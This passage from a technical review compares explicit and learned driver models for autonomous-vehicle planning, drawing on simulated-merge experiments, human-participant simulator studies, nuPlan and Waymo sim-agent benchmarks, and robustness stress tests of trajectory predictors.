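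In the random tests, the cognitive model's predicted paths were significantly closer to the real ones than those of Trajectron++ on all three datasets. In the hard tests, the two models did not differ significantly. The cognitive model did less well at predicting the decision itself. In eight comparisons with Trajectron++ on random cases, it did better in one and worse in two. On hard cases, it did better in none and worse in two. It was much more robust than logistic regression, which it beat in six of eight hard comparisons and never lost to.

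The cognitive model calculates only whether and when a driver will go. To turn this into a path, Schumann and colleagues used two copies of Trajectron++, one trained on drivers who went and one on drivers who waited. The advantage in predicted paths therefore shows that a good estimate of the timing can improve a network's paths. It does not show that the theory can replace the network.

The conditions also favoured the cognitive model. It can use only the current positions and speeds of two cars, so Schumann and colleagues restricted the other methods to much the same information, although Trajectron++ can normally use a longer history and data on more road users. They also chose the best of 16 versions of the cognitive model using the same test cases they then used to compare it with the other methods. Overall, the study supports the claim that a model based on theory can predict about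 as well as a learned one when both have little information. The cognitive model also works only where drivers have a few clear options, and engineers cannot train it with the efficient methods they use for neural networks.

### A modelled driver as a legal standard

Punzo and colleagues point out that driver models are also part of vehicle approval, for example in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The regulation's standard is a "competent and careful" human driver. A model of that driver helps to separate the collisions a system should prevent from those no reasonable driver could have avoided.

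The parameters of such a model determine which collisions count as avoidable. Suppose a car cuts in and then holds a speed 10 m/s below that of the vehicle behind it. A driver who responds after 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs a gap of about 14 metres to avoid a collision. With a response time of 1.25 seconds, the driver needs about 19 metres. If an automated vehicle hits a car that cut in 17 metres ahead, it therefore fails the test only if the model uses the shorter response time.

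Recordings of ordinary traffic are a poor source for these numbers. A fitted model reproduces the drivers in the recordings, whether or not they were careful, and most of the versions that Punzo and colleagues fitted would crash at least once every 1,000 kilometres. A test on recorded near-crashes would be more relevant. Engineers could start the modelled driver in the same situation as the real one, compare when and how hard each brakes, and check whether the model avoids a collision. These recordings are also biased, because they include only drivers who avoided a crash. A model that crashes in one of these cases has done worse than the recorded driver, but other drivers might have crashed too.

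## Experiments with simulated drivers and with people in simulators

Unlike recordings, experiments can show how drivers respond to the ego vehicle. The experimenter writes the rule that a simulated driver follows, so a study can measure what happens when the ego vehicle's driver model is right and when it is wrong. Nobody knows the rule that a person in a simulator follows, but the experimenter can set the starting speeds and positions, repeat the same encounter many times and watch the person react.

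### Merging ahead of a simulated driver

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared explicit and learned driver models on a simulated merge. The ego vehicle is in the middle of three lanes, and trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead. Another car starts behind the ego vehicle, in the middle or left lane. The ego vehicle earns the most reward if it moves left in front of this car, but the driver has to make room. If the ego vehicle lets the car pass first, it makes less progress.

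The simulated driver plans five time steps ahead, choosing the actions with the highest reward. The reward favors keeping away from the ego vehicle and the lane edges, staying on the road, moving forward and using the controls gently. The driver is also given the ego vehicle's plan, which Swamy and colleagues admit amounts to mind-reading.

The reward-based driver model makes exactly these assumptions and has to learn only how much the driver cares about each term. The neural driver model is a small network that predicts the driver's actions from both cars' recent motion and the ego vehicle's plan. With either model, a planner then searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome. Swamy and colleagues also tested model-free learning, in which the ego vehicle learns by trial and error which actions lead to high reward, without predicting the driver.

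| Method | Source of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based model | Ego vehicle drives near the other car at constant speed | Merged ahead from the start, then improved |
| Network | The same | Kept letting the other car pass |
| Network | Ego vehicle acts on the network's predictions, and the network retrains on what happens | Kept letting the other car pass |
| Network | As above, plus data from an ego vehicle that plans with the driver's true rule | Matched the reward-based model, with about ten times as much data |
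| Model-free learning | Trial and error | Earned less, with several orders of magnitude more data |

Both driver models first trained on a simulated driver who was alone on the road, and afterwards they predicted ordinary driving about equally well. But the reward-based model started with an advantage because it contained a term for avoiding other cars, so it predicted that the driver would slow down if the ego vehicle moved in. The network had no examples of a driver reacting to another car, and it predicted much the same motion whatever the ego vehicle planned. The planner using the network therefore found no benefit in merging first.

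Letting the ego vehicle drive and collect its own data did not solve this problem. Because the network predicted that the driver would not make room, the ego vehicle never tried to merge ahead, so the new data never showed a driver making room. The problem was solved only when the network received data from an ego vehicle that was already following the right plan. Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of human drivers could provide such data where people already do what the ego vehicle should do.

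When its assumptions were correct, the explicit model needed far less data. The test's design partly explains this result, since the simulated driver followed the model's own equation. Swamy and colleagues add that the reward-based model could also have become stuck if its early training had given no weight to avoiding other cars and its later data had contained no reactions.

### Drivers who break the model's assumptions

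They then changed the simulated driver in eight ways and left the structure of the reward-based model as it was.

| Simulated driver | Difference from the model |
|---|---|
| Blind spots | Sees other cars only within two cones |
| Cautious | Swerves out of the lane if the ego vehicle turns slightly towards it |
| Short-sighted | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Different sense of distance | Tolerates cars alongside better than cars in the same lane |
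| Limited controls | Accelerates and turns at most half as hard |
| Protective of blind spots | Avoids having a car in a blind spot |
| Panicking | Has limited controls and stops at once if a car is less than two lengths behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to get in front of the ego vehicle |

Both driver models learned from each new driver, and the network received the ideal kind of data where possible. The reward-based model led to higher reward at first in every case. With enough data, the network matched it in most cases but never exceeded it.

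The short-sighted, panicking and limited drivers were easy cases because they all drove more slowly, which left room for the merge even though the reward-based model was wrong about the reason. The aggressive driver is a more informative case. The reward-based model predicted that this driver would slow down considerably more than they did, but the ego vehicle still got a higher reward with this prediction than with the network's.

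This happened because the planner looked only a few steps ahead. Suppose that being in front of the other car earns 1 unit of reward per time step, and that squeezing in carries a penalty of 3 units if the driver slows down and 8 if the driver doesn't. Suppose also that the driver won't slow down. Over five steps, a planner that predicts this correctly calculates 5 − 8 = −3 and waits. A planner that wrongly predicts the driver will slow down calculates 5 − 3 = 2 and merges. Over 20 steps, merging is actually worth 20 − 8 = 12, so the wrong prediction produced the better plan. It made the planner underestimate the penalty for merging, which offset its failure to count later progress.

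Two such errors may not cancel. If the driver's refusal to slow down led to a crash with a penalty of 30 units, the same wrong prediction would make the planner merge and lose 10 units over 20 steps. A planner that planned 20 steps ahead and predicted the driver correctly would merge in the first case and wait in the second.

A more accurate prediction may also fail to improve the plan. In an earlier version of the study, the ego vehicle approached from behind and tried to make the driver move over. Swamy and colleagues found that most wrong predictions still led to the correct plan, because most of them had the driver leaving the lane anyway. They designed the merge so that the ego vehicle's influence on the driver would matter. A planner's score is therefore weak evidence of its driver model's accuracy unless the test includes situations in which a wrong prediction leads to a bad plan.

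The reward-based model also tended to do better when it was trained on the original driver and tested with a modified one. It still predicted that slower drivers would leave room, whereas the network predicted poorly once the traffic no longer resembled its training data. This supports the claim that explicit structure helps under distribution shift, although the same short-sighted planner produced these scores.

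Swamy and colleagues expect neural models to overtake reward-based ones on average, given enough data of the right kind, and do not conclude that explicit models are better in general. They also note that in other tasks a false assumption might combine particularly badly with a short horizon. Their drivers are hypothetical, and a real person may depart from the model in several of these ways at once, or in a way that nobody simulated.

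### A planner that influences people

The reward-based planner in these tests closely resembles one that Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues had tried with people in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). Their planner deliberately uses the ego vehicle's influence on other drivers' actions.

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes the method in detail. Inverse reinforcement learning first estimates a driver's reward function from people's driving in a simulator. The planner then assumes that the driver will choose the best response to the ego vehicle's plan, as a Stackelberg follower does. It searches for the plan that gives the ego vehicle the highest reward given that predicted response, carries out the first step and plans again.

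To search efficiently, the planner needs to know how the driver's response changes when its own plan changes slightly. At the driver's best action, the slope of the driver's reward is zero, which means that a slightly different action would gain nothing. A change in the ego vehicle's plan tilts the slope, and the driver has to adjust until it is zero again. For a single action on each side, this gives

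change in driver's action per unit change in ego vehicle's action = −(effect of ego vehicle's action on the slope) / (effect of driver's action on the slope)

Suppose the driver wants to travel at 30 m/s but also to match the speed r of the ego vehicle ahead, so that the reward for travelling at speed h is

−(h − 30)² − (h − r)²

The slope changes by 2 for each m/s of the ego vehicle's speed and by −4 for each m/s of the driver's, so the ratio is 0.5. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the ego vehicle slows by 2 m/s, the model predicts the driver will slow by 1 m/s. For a driver who hasn't noticed the ego vehicle, the second term is missing and the true ratio is zero. The gap then closes at 2 m/s, twice as fast as predicted.

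Ten licensed drivers tested the planner in a two-dimensional driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the ego vehicle earned reward for driving fast and avoiding collisions. In the other condition, it also earned reward for causing a particular reaction in the human driver.

| Desired reaction | What the ego vehicle did | Effect on the participants |
|---|---|---|
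| Slow down | Merged in front of them | Drove significantly more slowly |
| Move left or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved significantly further to the intended side |
| Cross an intersection first | Backed up slightly | Went first significantly more often |

The optimisation produced these tactics without an engineer programming them. The study measured whether participants reacted in the intended direction and found strong evidence that they did, but it did not measure how accurately the model predicted their behaviour. In Sadigh's graphs, the participants' speeds moved towards those of a simulated driver who matches the model perfectly, but did not coincide with them.

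Many other driver models would have been good enough for the first tactic. The IDM, for example, also predicts that a driver will brake when a car merges close in front. The experiment therefore shows that predictions from the learned reward can be useful, but not that people maximise that reward.

### When the driver does not respond

The planner uses a single predicted response and doesn't calculate the probability of any other. If it merges to slow a driver down and the driver keeps going, it can only replan from its current position. No safety threshold (δ) limits how often this may happen. Sadigh acknowledges that the model would fail with hostile drivers, that some people would not brake for a car merging in front of them, and that the same person may behave differently when distracted by a phone.

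The proposed remedy is for the ego vehicle to test the driver first. It keeps a set of possible driver types, each with its own reward, and chooses actions that those types would respond to differently. Before merging, for example, it might edge towards the next lane. An attentive driver will probably react, while a distracted one will not. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018) reports that this approach identifies drivers significantly better than passive observation.

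With the confidence-based methods, the ego vehicle may detect that a driver is inattentive only after the merge has begun. Probing gives the driver a reason to react while the ego vehicle can still back out. But the ego vehicle can recognise only the driver types in its set, and it could still mistake an unrelated slowdown for a reaction.

People may also dislike being tested or influenced by a car. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) observes that cars are becoming more aggressive as planners use more game theory, and proposes making courtesy one of the planner's aims.

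### The same planner in virtual reality

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) point out in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* that tests of such planners with people often report a single trial or a few selected examples. They put a version of the 2016 planner into a more realistic simulator and adjusted its reward weights for the new task. Twenty people took part in pairs, wearing virtual-reality headsets with eye tracking. Each drove 40 merges, sometimes on the highway and sometimes on the ramp. Half were against the other participant and half against the automated vehicle, but participants believed they were always driving against each other.

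Collisions occurred in about 1 percent of trials between people and 3 percent of trials with the automated vehicle. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 14 collisions in total, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Other measures showed clearer differences. Participants spent significantly more time looking at the automated vehicle than at a human-driven car, which Scarì and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. With the automated vehicle, they also reported feeling safe less often at the end of the merge. Thirteen of the twenty noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and one wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Nobody had told them that two of the colours marked automated vehicles.

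The participants who noticed a difference also changed how they drove. Five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead of the unpredictable car. Seven became more careful and kept their distance or let it go first. A planner that used one learned reward for everyone would mispredict at least one of these groups. Both reactions developed during the experiment, so data from people's first encounters with an autonomous vehicle may not describe their later ones.

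Most participants were students and researchers at a technical university, and different reward weights might have made the car drive more smoothly. Even so, the results show that a count of successful merges can leave out a lot.

### Two people resolving a merge

Both user studies tested a planner that assigns the human driver the role of responding. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, examined whether people divide the roles this way among themselves. Nine pairs of participants drove towards a point where two lanes joined. Each participant saw both cars from above and controlled only the accelerator and brake. Neither had right of way, and the cars would always collide if both held their speed. Each pair drove 11 combinations of starting positions and speeds ten times each, and only 28 of the 990 merges ended in a collision.

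The starting conditions largely determined who went first. When neither driver had an advantage, each side won about half the time. In five of the other ten conditions, the same side went first in every merge without a collision, whichever pair was driving. Siebinga and colleagues fitted a formula to the results. Without its small bias towards one side, which was not significant, it is

chance of going first = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.15x + 3.41y))

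where x is how many metres ahead the driver would be at the merge point if both cars held their speed, and y is how much faster the driver is going in m/s. A driver who would be 4 metres ahead at equal speed goes first about 99 percent of the time. If that driver is also 0.8 m/s faster, the chance falls to about 87 percent. The faster driver has to start further back to have the same projected lead, and so usually appears to be behind when the decision begins.

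Researchers have labelled drivers in recorded traffic as rude if they pass a merging car and courteous if they let it in. Siebinga and colleagues warn that the cars' positions and speeds may explain much of this difference. A planner that infers a driver's character without accounting for them could classify a driver as aggressive for having arrived first, then predict the wrong behaviour in the next encounter.

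The pedal data showed that participants chose an acceleration, held it for a while and then switched abruptly to another, so their speeds plotted over time formed straight lines with sharp corners. Recordings from above hardly show this pattern. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep it until it no longer works, rather than search for the best action at every moment.

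This contradicts reward-based models in which the driver optimises continuously, including versions that add noise to each choice. The difference affects predicted positions. A driver who holds an acceleration of 1 m/s² for three seconds ends up 4.5 metres ahead of where they would have been at constant speed. Random accelerations of the same size that change every tenth of a second would mostly cancel out.

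### Drivers who respond to each other

In most merges, both participants acted as soon as they gained control, and usually one sped up while the other slowed down. They had evidently formed the same expectation of who would go first while watching the cars approach.

Siebinga (2024), in *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, criticises driver models that leave out this mutual adjustment. Many of them make what the dissertation calls the one-way interaction assumption, that the modelled driver responds to the surrounding traffic but the traffic does not respond to the driver. The best-response model makes a similar assumption. Although the ego vehicle revises its plan at every step, the modelled driver treats that plan as fixed and never speeds up to get the ego vehicle to give way.

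Suppose the ego vehicle and a human driver are level as they approach the merge. The planner predicts that the driver will slow down if the ego vehicle accelerates, so it accelerates. The driver expects the ego vehicle to yield and accelerates too. Combining two one-way models would not necessarily reproduce how people resolve this conflict, because each model only describes a reaction to behavior that is already given.

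Siebinga proposes a joint model of both drivers. Each driver has a plan, communicates it through the car's motion and forms a belief about what the other will do. Drivers make a new plan only when their plan and belief together imply too much risk. The model reproduces who went first in the experiment, the gaps between the cars and the periods of constant acceleration. It also reproduces misunderstandings in which both drivers begin with the same action.

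This is promising, but Siebinga had used the same experiment to improve an earlier version of the model, so the agreement is not an independent test. The experiment was also simple. The participants did not steer, faced no physical danger and merged with the same partner 110 times, so they could learn each other's habits. On a real ramp, the two drivers are strangers and one usually has right of way. Siebinga and colleagues expect the results to matter much less for neural models, which do not assume that drivers optimise anything.

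*General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) puts two agents controlled by large language models into the same merging task, without task-specific training or parameter fitting, and compares them with the human pairs.

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) instead analyses an intersection experiment that varies the automated vehicle's behaviour. The experiment involved 50 New York drivers and three styles of vehicle. One always yields, one never yields, and the third is controlled by a neural network trained on encounters between people. The one-way assumption holds by design for the vehicle that never yields, because only the human can give way. The network-controlled vehicle and the driver can each respond to the other, so a driver model that fits encounters with the never-yielding vehicle may fail with the network-controlled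 one.

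## Closed-loop benchmarks and stress tests

A study with human participants can compare only a few planners. To compare dozens, researchers use benchmarks, which fix the scenarios, the simulated traffic and the scoring. The nuPlan benchmark starts each scenario from a moment in its recordings and lets a planner drive the ego vehicle from there. It scores closed-loop drives on collisions, progress, comfort and similar measures, and open-loop plans on how closely they match the path the human driver took.

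### Simple rules ahead of neural networks

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, compares three basic planners. The table gives their scores out of 100. The other cars replay their recorded motion in one closed-loop mode and follow the IDM in the second.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line at constant speed | 22 | 32 | 37 |
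| IDM | 30 | 73 | 76 |
| Neural network | 52 | 47 | 46 |

The network learned to imitate human drivers from top-down images of the scene. It came closest to the human driver's path but drove much worse than the IDM.

PDM-Closed, a planner that also relies on the IDM, won nuPlan's 2023 competition. It assumes that all other road users will hold their speed, uses the IDM to generate 15 plans with different target speeds, scores each plan for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and follows the one with the highest score. On Val14, a widely used set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, *MDG* (2025) reports that PDM-Closed scores 92.8 in replayed traffic and 92.1 in IDM traffic. The plain IDM scores 75.6 and 77.3, and PlanTF, a transformer that imitates human drivers, scores 84.3 and 77.0.

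PDM-Open, a network from the same team as PDM-Closed, forecasts the ego vehicle's path from its own motion and the centre line of its lane. It does well in open loop, although it has no information about other road users. In closed loop it scores 54, according to *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024).

PDM-Closed uses one of the simplest driver models possible. If a planner can score 92 with it, the benchmark hardly tests prediction. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) also argues that high scores on Val14 require no reasoning about how others will behave.

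### IDM planners in IDM traffic

The result also looks circular, because the IDM controls both the winning planner and the reactive traffic. The simulated cars follow the centre of their lane and respond only to the car ahead. They never cut in, and they brake whenever the ego vehicle moves in front of them, so a planner that assumes orderly traffic will rarely encounter behaviour that violates that assumption.

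Replayed traffic provides a check on this circularity because its cars repeat the recorded movements of human drivers. PDM-Closed scores slightly higher in replayed traffic than in IDM traffic, so the circularity does not explain its high score. The circularity does affect the comparison with learned planners. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner, a network trained on human driving, scores 90 in replayed traffic and 83 in IDM traffic. PDM-Closed leads it by about 3 points in replayed traffic and 9 in IDM traffic. A proposed explanation is that imitation-trained planners have learned from recorded traffic and adapt badly to cars that follow the IDM.

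Replay is biased towards planners that copy the human driver, because the other cars in the recording left room only for the path that driver took.

The scoring can also bias results for or against a planner. *MDG* marks PDM-Closed as using prior knowledge of the scoring, because PDM-Closed chooses among its plans by criteria like the benchmark's. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that some of nuPlan's measures compare the planner's drive with the recorded human drive, so they penalise a planner that drives well but differently.

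By 2025 the gap on Val14 had nearly closed. *CaRL* trains a planner by trial and error in simulation instead of by imitation, and the planner scores 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in IDM traffic.

### Rankings in learned traffic

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM cars with a diffusion model trained on recorded driving. The table shows closed-loop scores on a random set of nuPlan scenarios and on a hard set.

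| Planner | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| IDM | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |

In IDM traffic, the replayed human drive scores 16 points lower than PDM-Closed on the random set. The human was responding to the original cars, and a replayed drive can't adjust when the IDM cars behave differently. In learned traffic, the human drive scores highest. PDM-Closed still leads the other planners on the random set, but PlanTF and Diffusion Planner both beat it on the hard set.

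This is good evidence that the choice of traffic can change a ranking, though two features of the test favour the networks. First, only the cars that interact most with the ego vehicle use the learned model, while the rest replay their recordings, so the scene stays close to what the human driver faced. Second, the hard set consists of scenarios on which PDM-Closed had done badly. Not all the learned planners gained, either, since the image-based network scored slightly lower in learned traffic on both sets.

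Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *When Planners Meet Reality* using SMART, a network that, like MotionLM, picks each road user's next half-second of movement from a set of tokens. They found that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are, and that the size of this effect differs enough between planners to change their ranking. Others have since adopted SMART traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025), for example, tests a game-theoretic planner with replayed, IDM-controlled and SMART-controlled cars.

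Distelzweig and colleagues used eight kinds of traffic. Besides the IDM, SMART and replay, they trained networks by self-play, in which copies of one network control every car and learn by trial and error. Some of these networks drive aggressively and others cautiously. They chose 1,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset at random and 1,000 for how much the road users interact. A drive scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and lane keeping.

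| Planner | Interactive, IDM traffic | Interactive, SMART traffic | Random, IDM traffic | Random, SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.1 | 15.7 | 55.2 | 52.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 24.0 | 30.4 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| SMART | 27.7 | 36.2 | 47.7 | 46.1 |
| Self-play network | 46.7 | 48.5 | 58.8 | 56.5 |
| PDM-Closed with self-play network | 48.5 | 54.1 | 65.8 | 64.4 |

Excluding the combined planner in the last row, the self-play network ranked first on the interactive set and PDM-Closed ranked first on the random set. Within each set, the order of these four planners was the same under all eight traffic models.

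PDM-Closed did poorly on the interactive set partly because it cannot change lanes, a limitation that has little to do with prediction. The selection favoured scenarios in which the ego vehicle has to turn or change lanes to reach its goal. PDM-Closed's score also depended on the surrounding drivers, ranging from 16.5 among cautious drivers, who hesitated and blocked its way, to 34.0 among aggressive ones.

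The self-play network almost never collided with copies of itself, but its collision rate in IDM traffic was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve over 100 billion training steps. It had learned to drive among drivers like itself, which is the same circularity found in the IDM benchmark.

### Prediction error and driving performance

Planners differ in many ways besides their driver models. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) kept the planner fixed and changed only the predictor. They trained eight predictors on simulator traffic and measured their open-loop error. Then they ran the planner with each predictor for 50 simulated drives among cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The driving score combined safety, speed and smoothness.

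They did this with two planners. RVO avoids collisions with a single predicted motion for each road user, while DESPOT samples many possible futures. If lower error always meant proportionally better driving, the correlation between error and driving performance would be −1. Based on the reported figures, it is about zero for RVO and about +0.65 for DESPOT, so vehicles using DESPOT tended to drive better with less accurate predictors. Tran and colleagues reject that relationship as implausible and not statistically reliable. They conclude that open-loop error does not reliably indicate how well a vehicle will drive.

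Their main reason is that in closed loop a predictor changes the situations it has to predict. If it wrongly predicts that the driver in the merge will speed up, the ego vehicle waits, the driver passes, and the next prediction is about a scene that is not in the recording.

When Tran and colleagues measured the error during the closed-loop drives instead, the correlations became about −0.77 for RVO and −0.51 for DESPOT. They report that the changed situations explain 77.0 percent of the mismatch for RVO and 70.3 percent for DESPOT. By the same measure, scoring several predicted paths instead of one explains another 70 percent for RVO. The total is well above 100 percent, so these aren't shares in the usual sense. With only eight predictors, a correlation of −0.51 could be due to chance, and Tran and colleagues themselves call the DESPOT result unsatisfactory.

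Computing time explained much of the remainder. DESPOT calls the predictor many times while it searches for a plan, so a slow predictor makes the plan worse. In real time, a predictor that assumes constant speed took 1 millisecond and gave a driving score of 0.753, while HiVT, a transformer, took 24 milliseconds and gave 0.616. When the simulator ran 30 times slower than real time, the constant-speed predictor scored 0.761 and HiVT scored 0.753. Even then, a predictor that assumes constant acceleration gave the best result, 0.779.

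Computers are faster now, so the penalty for a slow network should be smaller. The simulated road users followed the simulator's own motion model, so the sizes of these effects may differ with real people. The finding that open-loop error can mislead is more certain, because it is also supported by nuPlan's results and by Swamy and colleagues' merging scenario, where a wrong prediction produced a better plan.

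### What a realism score measures

The quality of a closed-loop test depends on how realistic its simulated drivers are. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge ranks traffic models by their realism. According to *ECoSim* (2026), each model receives the start of a recorded scene and simulates up to 128 road users for eight seconds, repeating the simulation to produce 32 versions.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains the scoring. For features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and distance to the road edge, a program estimates how probable the recorded behaviour is, given the simulated futures. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s, the model scores well on speed at that moment if half of the 32 futures put the car near that speed, and badly if only one does. The realism score is a weighted average of the feature scores, between 0 and 1, in which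 collisions count more than most features.

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (July 2026) compared models on the challenge's 2025 test. SMART-R1, a version of SMART fine-tuned by trial and error, scored 0.7855, and a diffusion model called VBD scored 0.7200. On the 2024 test, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a simulator based on fixed rules. Scores from different years aren't directly comparable. The 2025 edition added a measure of traffic-light violations, among other changes, according to the SMART-R1 paper, *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025).

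The usable range of scores is narrower than it looks. Distelzweig and colleagues applied the 2024 rules to their interactive scenarios and got 0.41 for random movement, 0.67 for the IDM, 0.74 for SMART and only 0.80 for the recording. The IDM never changes lanes, yet its score is two-thirds of the way from random movement to real traffic. Cornelisse (2025) writes in the workshop notes *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving* that it is hard to tell how much better 0.78 is than 0.76.

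Rare conflicts barely affect the score. If one scenario in 10,000 contains a near-crash, and a model that normally scores 0.78 gets zero on those, its average falls by less than 0.0001. There are also too few simulated futures to reveal rare events directly. If a model causes a collision in one future out of 1,000, a set of 32 will contain no collisions about 97 percent of the time.

A model that scores higher on realism can still crash more often. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that a version of SMART scored 0.755 but collided more often than a self-play network that had learned from a little human driving and scored 0.725. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes one way this can happen. Measurement errors in some recordings make a human-driven car appear to hit the edge of the road, so a simulated driver that stays on the road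 loses points. A manual review found such cases in about 6 percent of scenarios. The organisers had indicated they would revise the scoring for 2025.

Cornelisse reports that models of ordinary driving have become quite good, but that rare, high-stakes conflicts remain hard to model because data are scarce and people respond to them in many different ways. A benchmark that simulates traffic with SMART has the same gap. It can test how a planner merges among typical drivers, but offers little evidence of how the planner would respond to a driver looking at a phone.

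### Changing the road or the traffic

Stress tests change one thing in a scene and measure how much worse the predictions become. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021) changes the shape of the road. Its program adds bends ahead of a car without changing the car's past motion or the road behind it. A car could drive the added bends, and similar roads exist. On the original scenes, the best predictors kept every path on the road. The program could alter more than 60 percent of scenes so that a predicted path left the road. Training on altered scenes reduced such errors by 30 to 40 percent.

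Later networks failed the same test. In *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024), Wayformer's off-road measure rose from 0.68 to 4.16 on one dataset when the road changed, and from 2.73 to 8.89 on another. Training with a penalty for leaving the road lowered the measure on the first dataset's changed roads from 4.16 to 1.69. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that 66 percent of the paths from HPTR, a transformer, left the altered roads at some point, compared with 1 percent for the paper's own network, which builds its paths from the road boundaries. *Stay on Track* (2023) had already reduced off-road predictions by more than 90 percent by making existing networks predict in coordinates that follow the lane.

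A predictor from 2025 can therefore pass this test if its design includes the shape of the road. Wayformer and HPTR date from before 2024, so their failures don't establish how the larger networks of 2026 would do. But a network that always predicts that drivers will stay on the road can't predict when one will leave it.

*CausalAgents* (2022) tested whether predictors depend on road users that should not affect the prediction. It used labels marking which road users influence the ego vehicle's driver, and deleted the others from the scene. The correct prediction stays the same, so a sound predictor's error should hardly change. The error changed by 0.1 metres or less in most cases, but in some by more than a metre and occasionally by as much as 8 metres. Many predictions also became more accurate after the deletions, which suggests that irrelevant road users had been distorting the networks'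 predictions.

Larger datasets reduced the problem in that test. Current networks train on far more data, so they may be less sensitive, though this is inferred rather than measured.

Planners, at least, still struggle with unfamiliar manoeuvres in 2026. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* presents interPlan, a benchmark that adds situations such as parked cars that block the lane and pedestrians who step into the road. PDM-Closed scored 92 on Val14 but only 42 on interPlan, where it stops behind the parked cars and waits. The plain IDM fell from 77 to 31. Two years later, Distelzweig and colleagues measured interPlan scores of 25.8 for Diffusion Planner, 42.1 for their self-play network and 43.2 for that network combined with PDM-Closed, so the newer methods had hardly raised the best score.

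### Switching between predictors

Sun and colleagues tested a recurrent network and a planning-based model on unfamiliar roads. The planning-based model assumes that drivers want to make progress, keep to their lane and avoid collisions. In the roundabout test, the network's error rose sharply when cars took exits missing from its training data. It also rose from 0.37 to 1.69 metres on new maps, and from 0.36 to 7.09 metres when the observed positions contained random errors. The planning-based model's error rose only from about 0.82 metres to a little over 1 metre in each case. As a remedy, they used the network in common situations and switched to the planning-based model elsewhere.

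A switch needs a detector that recognises when the network is likely to be wrong. Sun and colleagues compared four:

- Five copies of the network make predictions, and the system switches if their final positions disagree.
- A second network learns to tell real past motion from generated motion, and the system switches if a car's past motion looks unlike the training data.
- A classifier looks at the prediction itself. It learns from the cases in the training data on which the network did worst.
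- The system watches what the driver does next and switches if the driver departs from the prediction.

The table shows the average error in metres under each change. The fourth detector appears twice, with a short and a long observation.

| Method | New exits | New maps | Position errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
| Planning-based model only | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Switch on disagreement | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
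| Switch on unusual past motion | 0.91 | not reported | 1.46 |
| Switch on classifier | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Switch after watching 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| Switch after watching 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Every detector improved on the network alone, but with new exits and position errors, switching models when the network's copies disagreed was worse than always using the planning-based model. The copies often agreed on a wrong prediction, which the detector then treated as reliable. The detector for unusual motion failed because it examined only a car's past motion, which may be the same whether the exit ahead is familiar or unfamiliar.

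The detector identified every bad prediction after 30 steps of observing the driver. However, the predictions were only 30 steps long, so by then the predicted period was over. After five steps, the detector was much less reliable. The confidence-based planners have the same problem.

The classifier was the best detector that could flag a bad prediction without waiting. It had learned signs of a bad prediction, such as a path that leaves the road or runs a stop sign, and these signs were still useful in unfamiliar places. Sun and colleagues point out that the classifier would miss a prediction that is wrong but plausible.

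False alarms added little error in these tests. In familiar roundabout traffic, the planning-based model's average error was only 0.2 metres larger than the network's, while failing to switch at a new exit added more than 2 metres on average. This favours a sensitive detector, but the tests measured prediction error without a planner, and both predictors were given each car's route. Tran and colleagues' results show that whether switching would make the ego vehicle drive better is a separate question.

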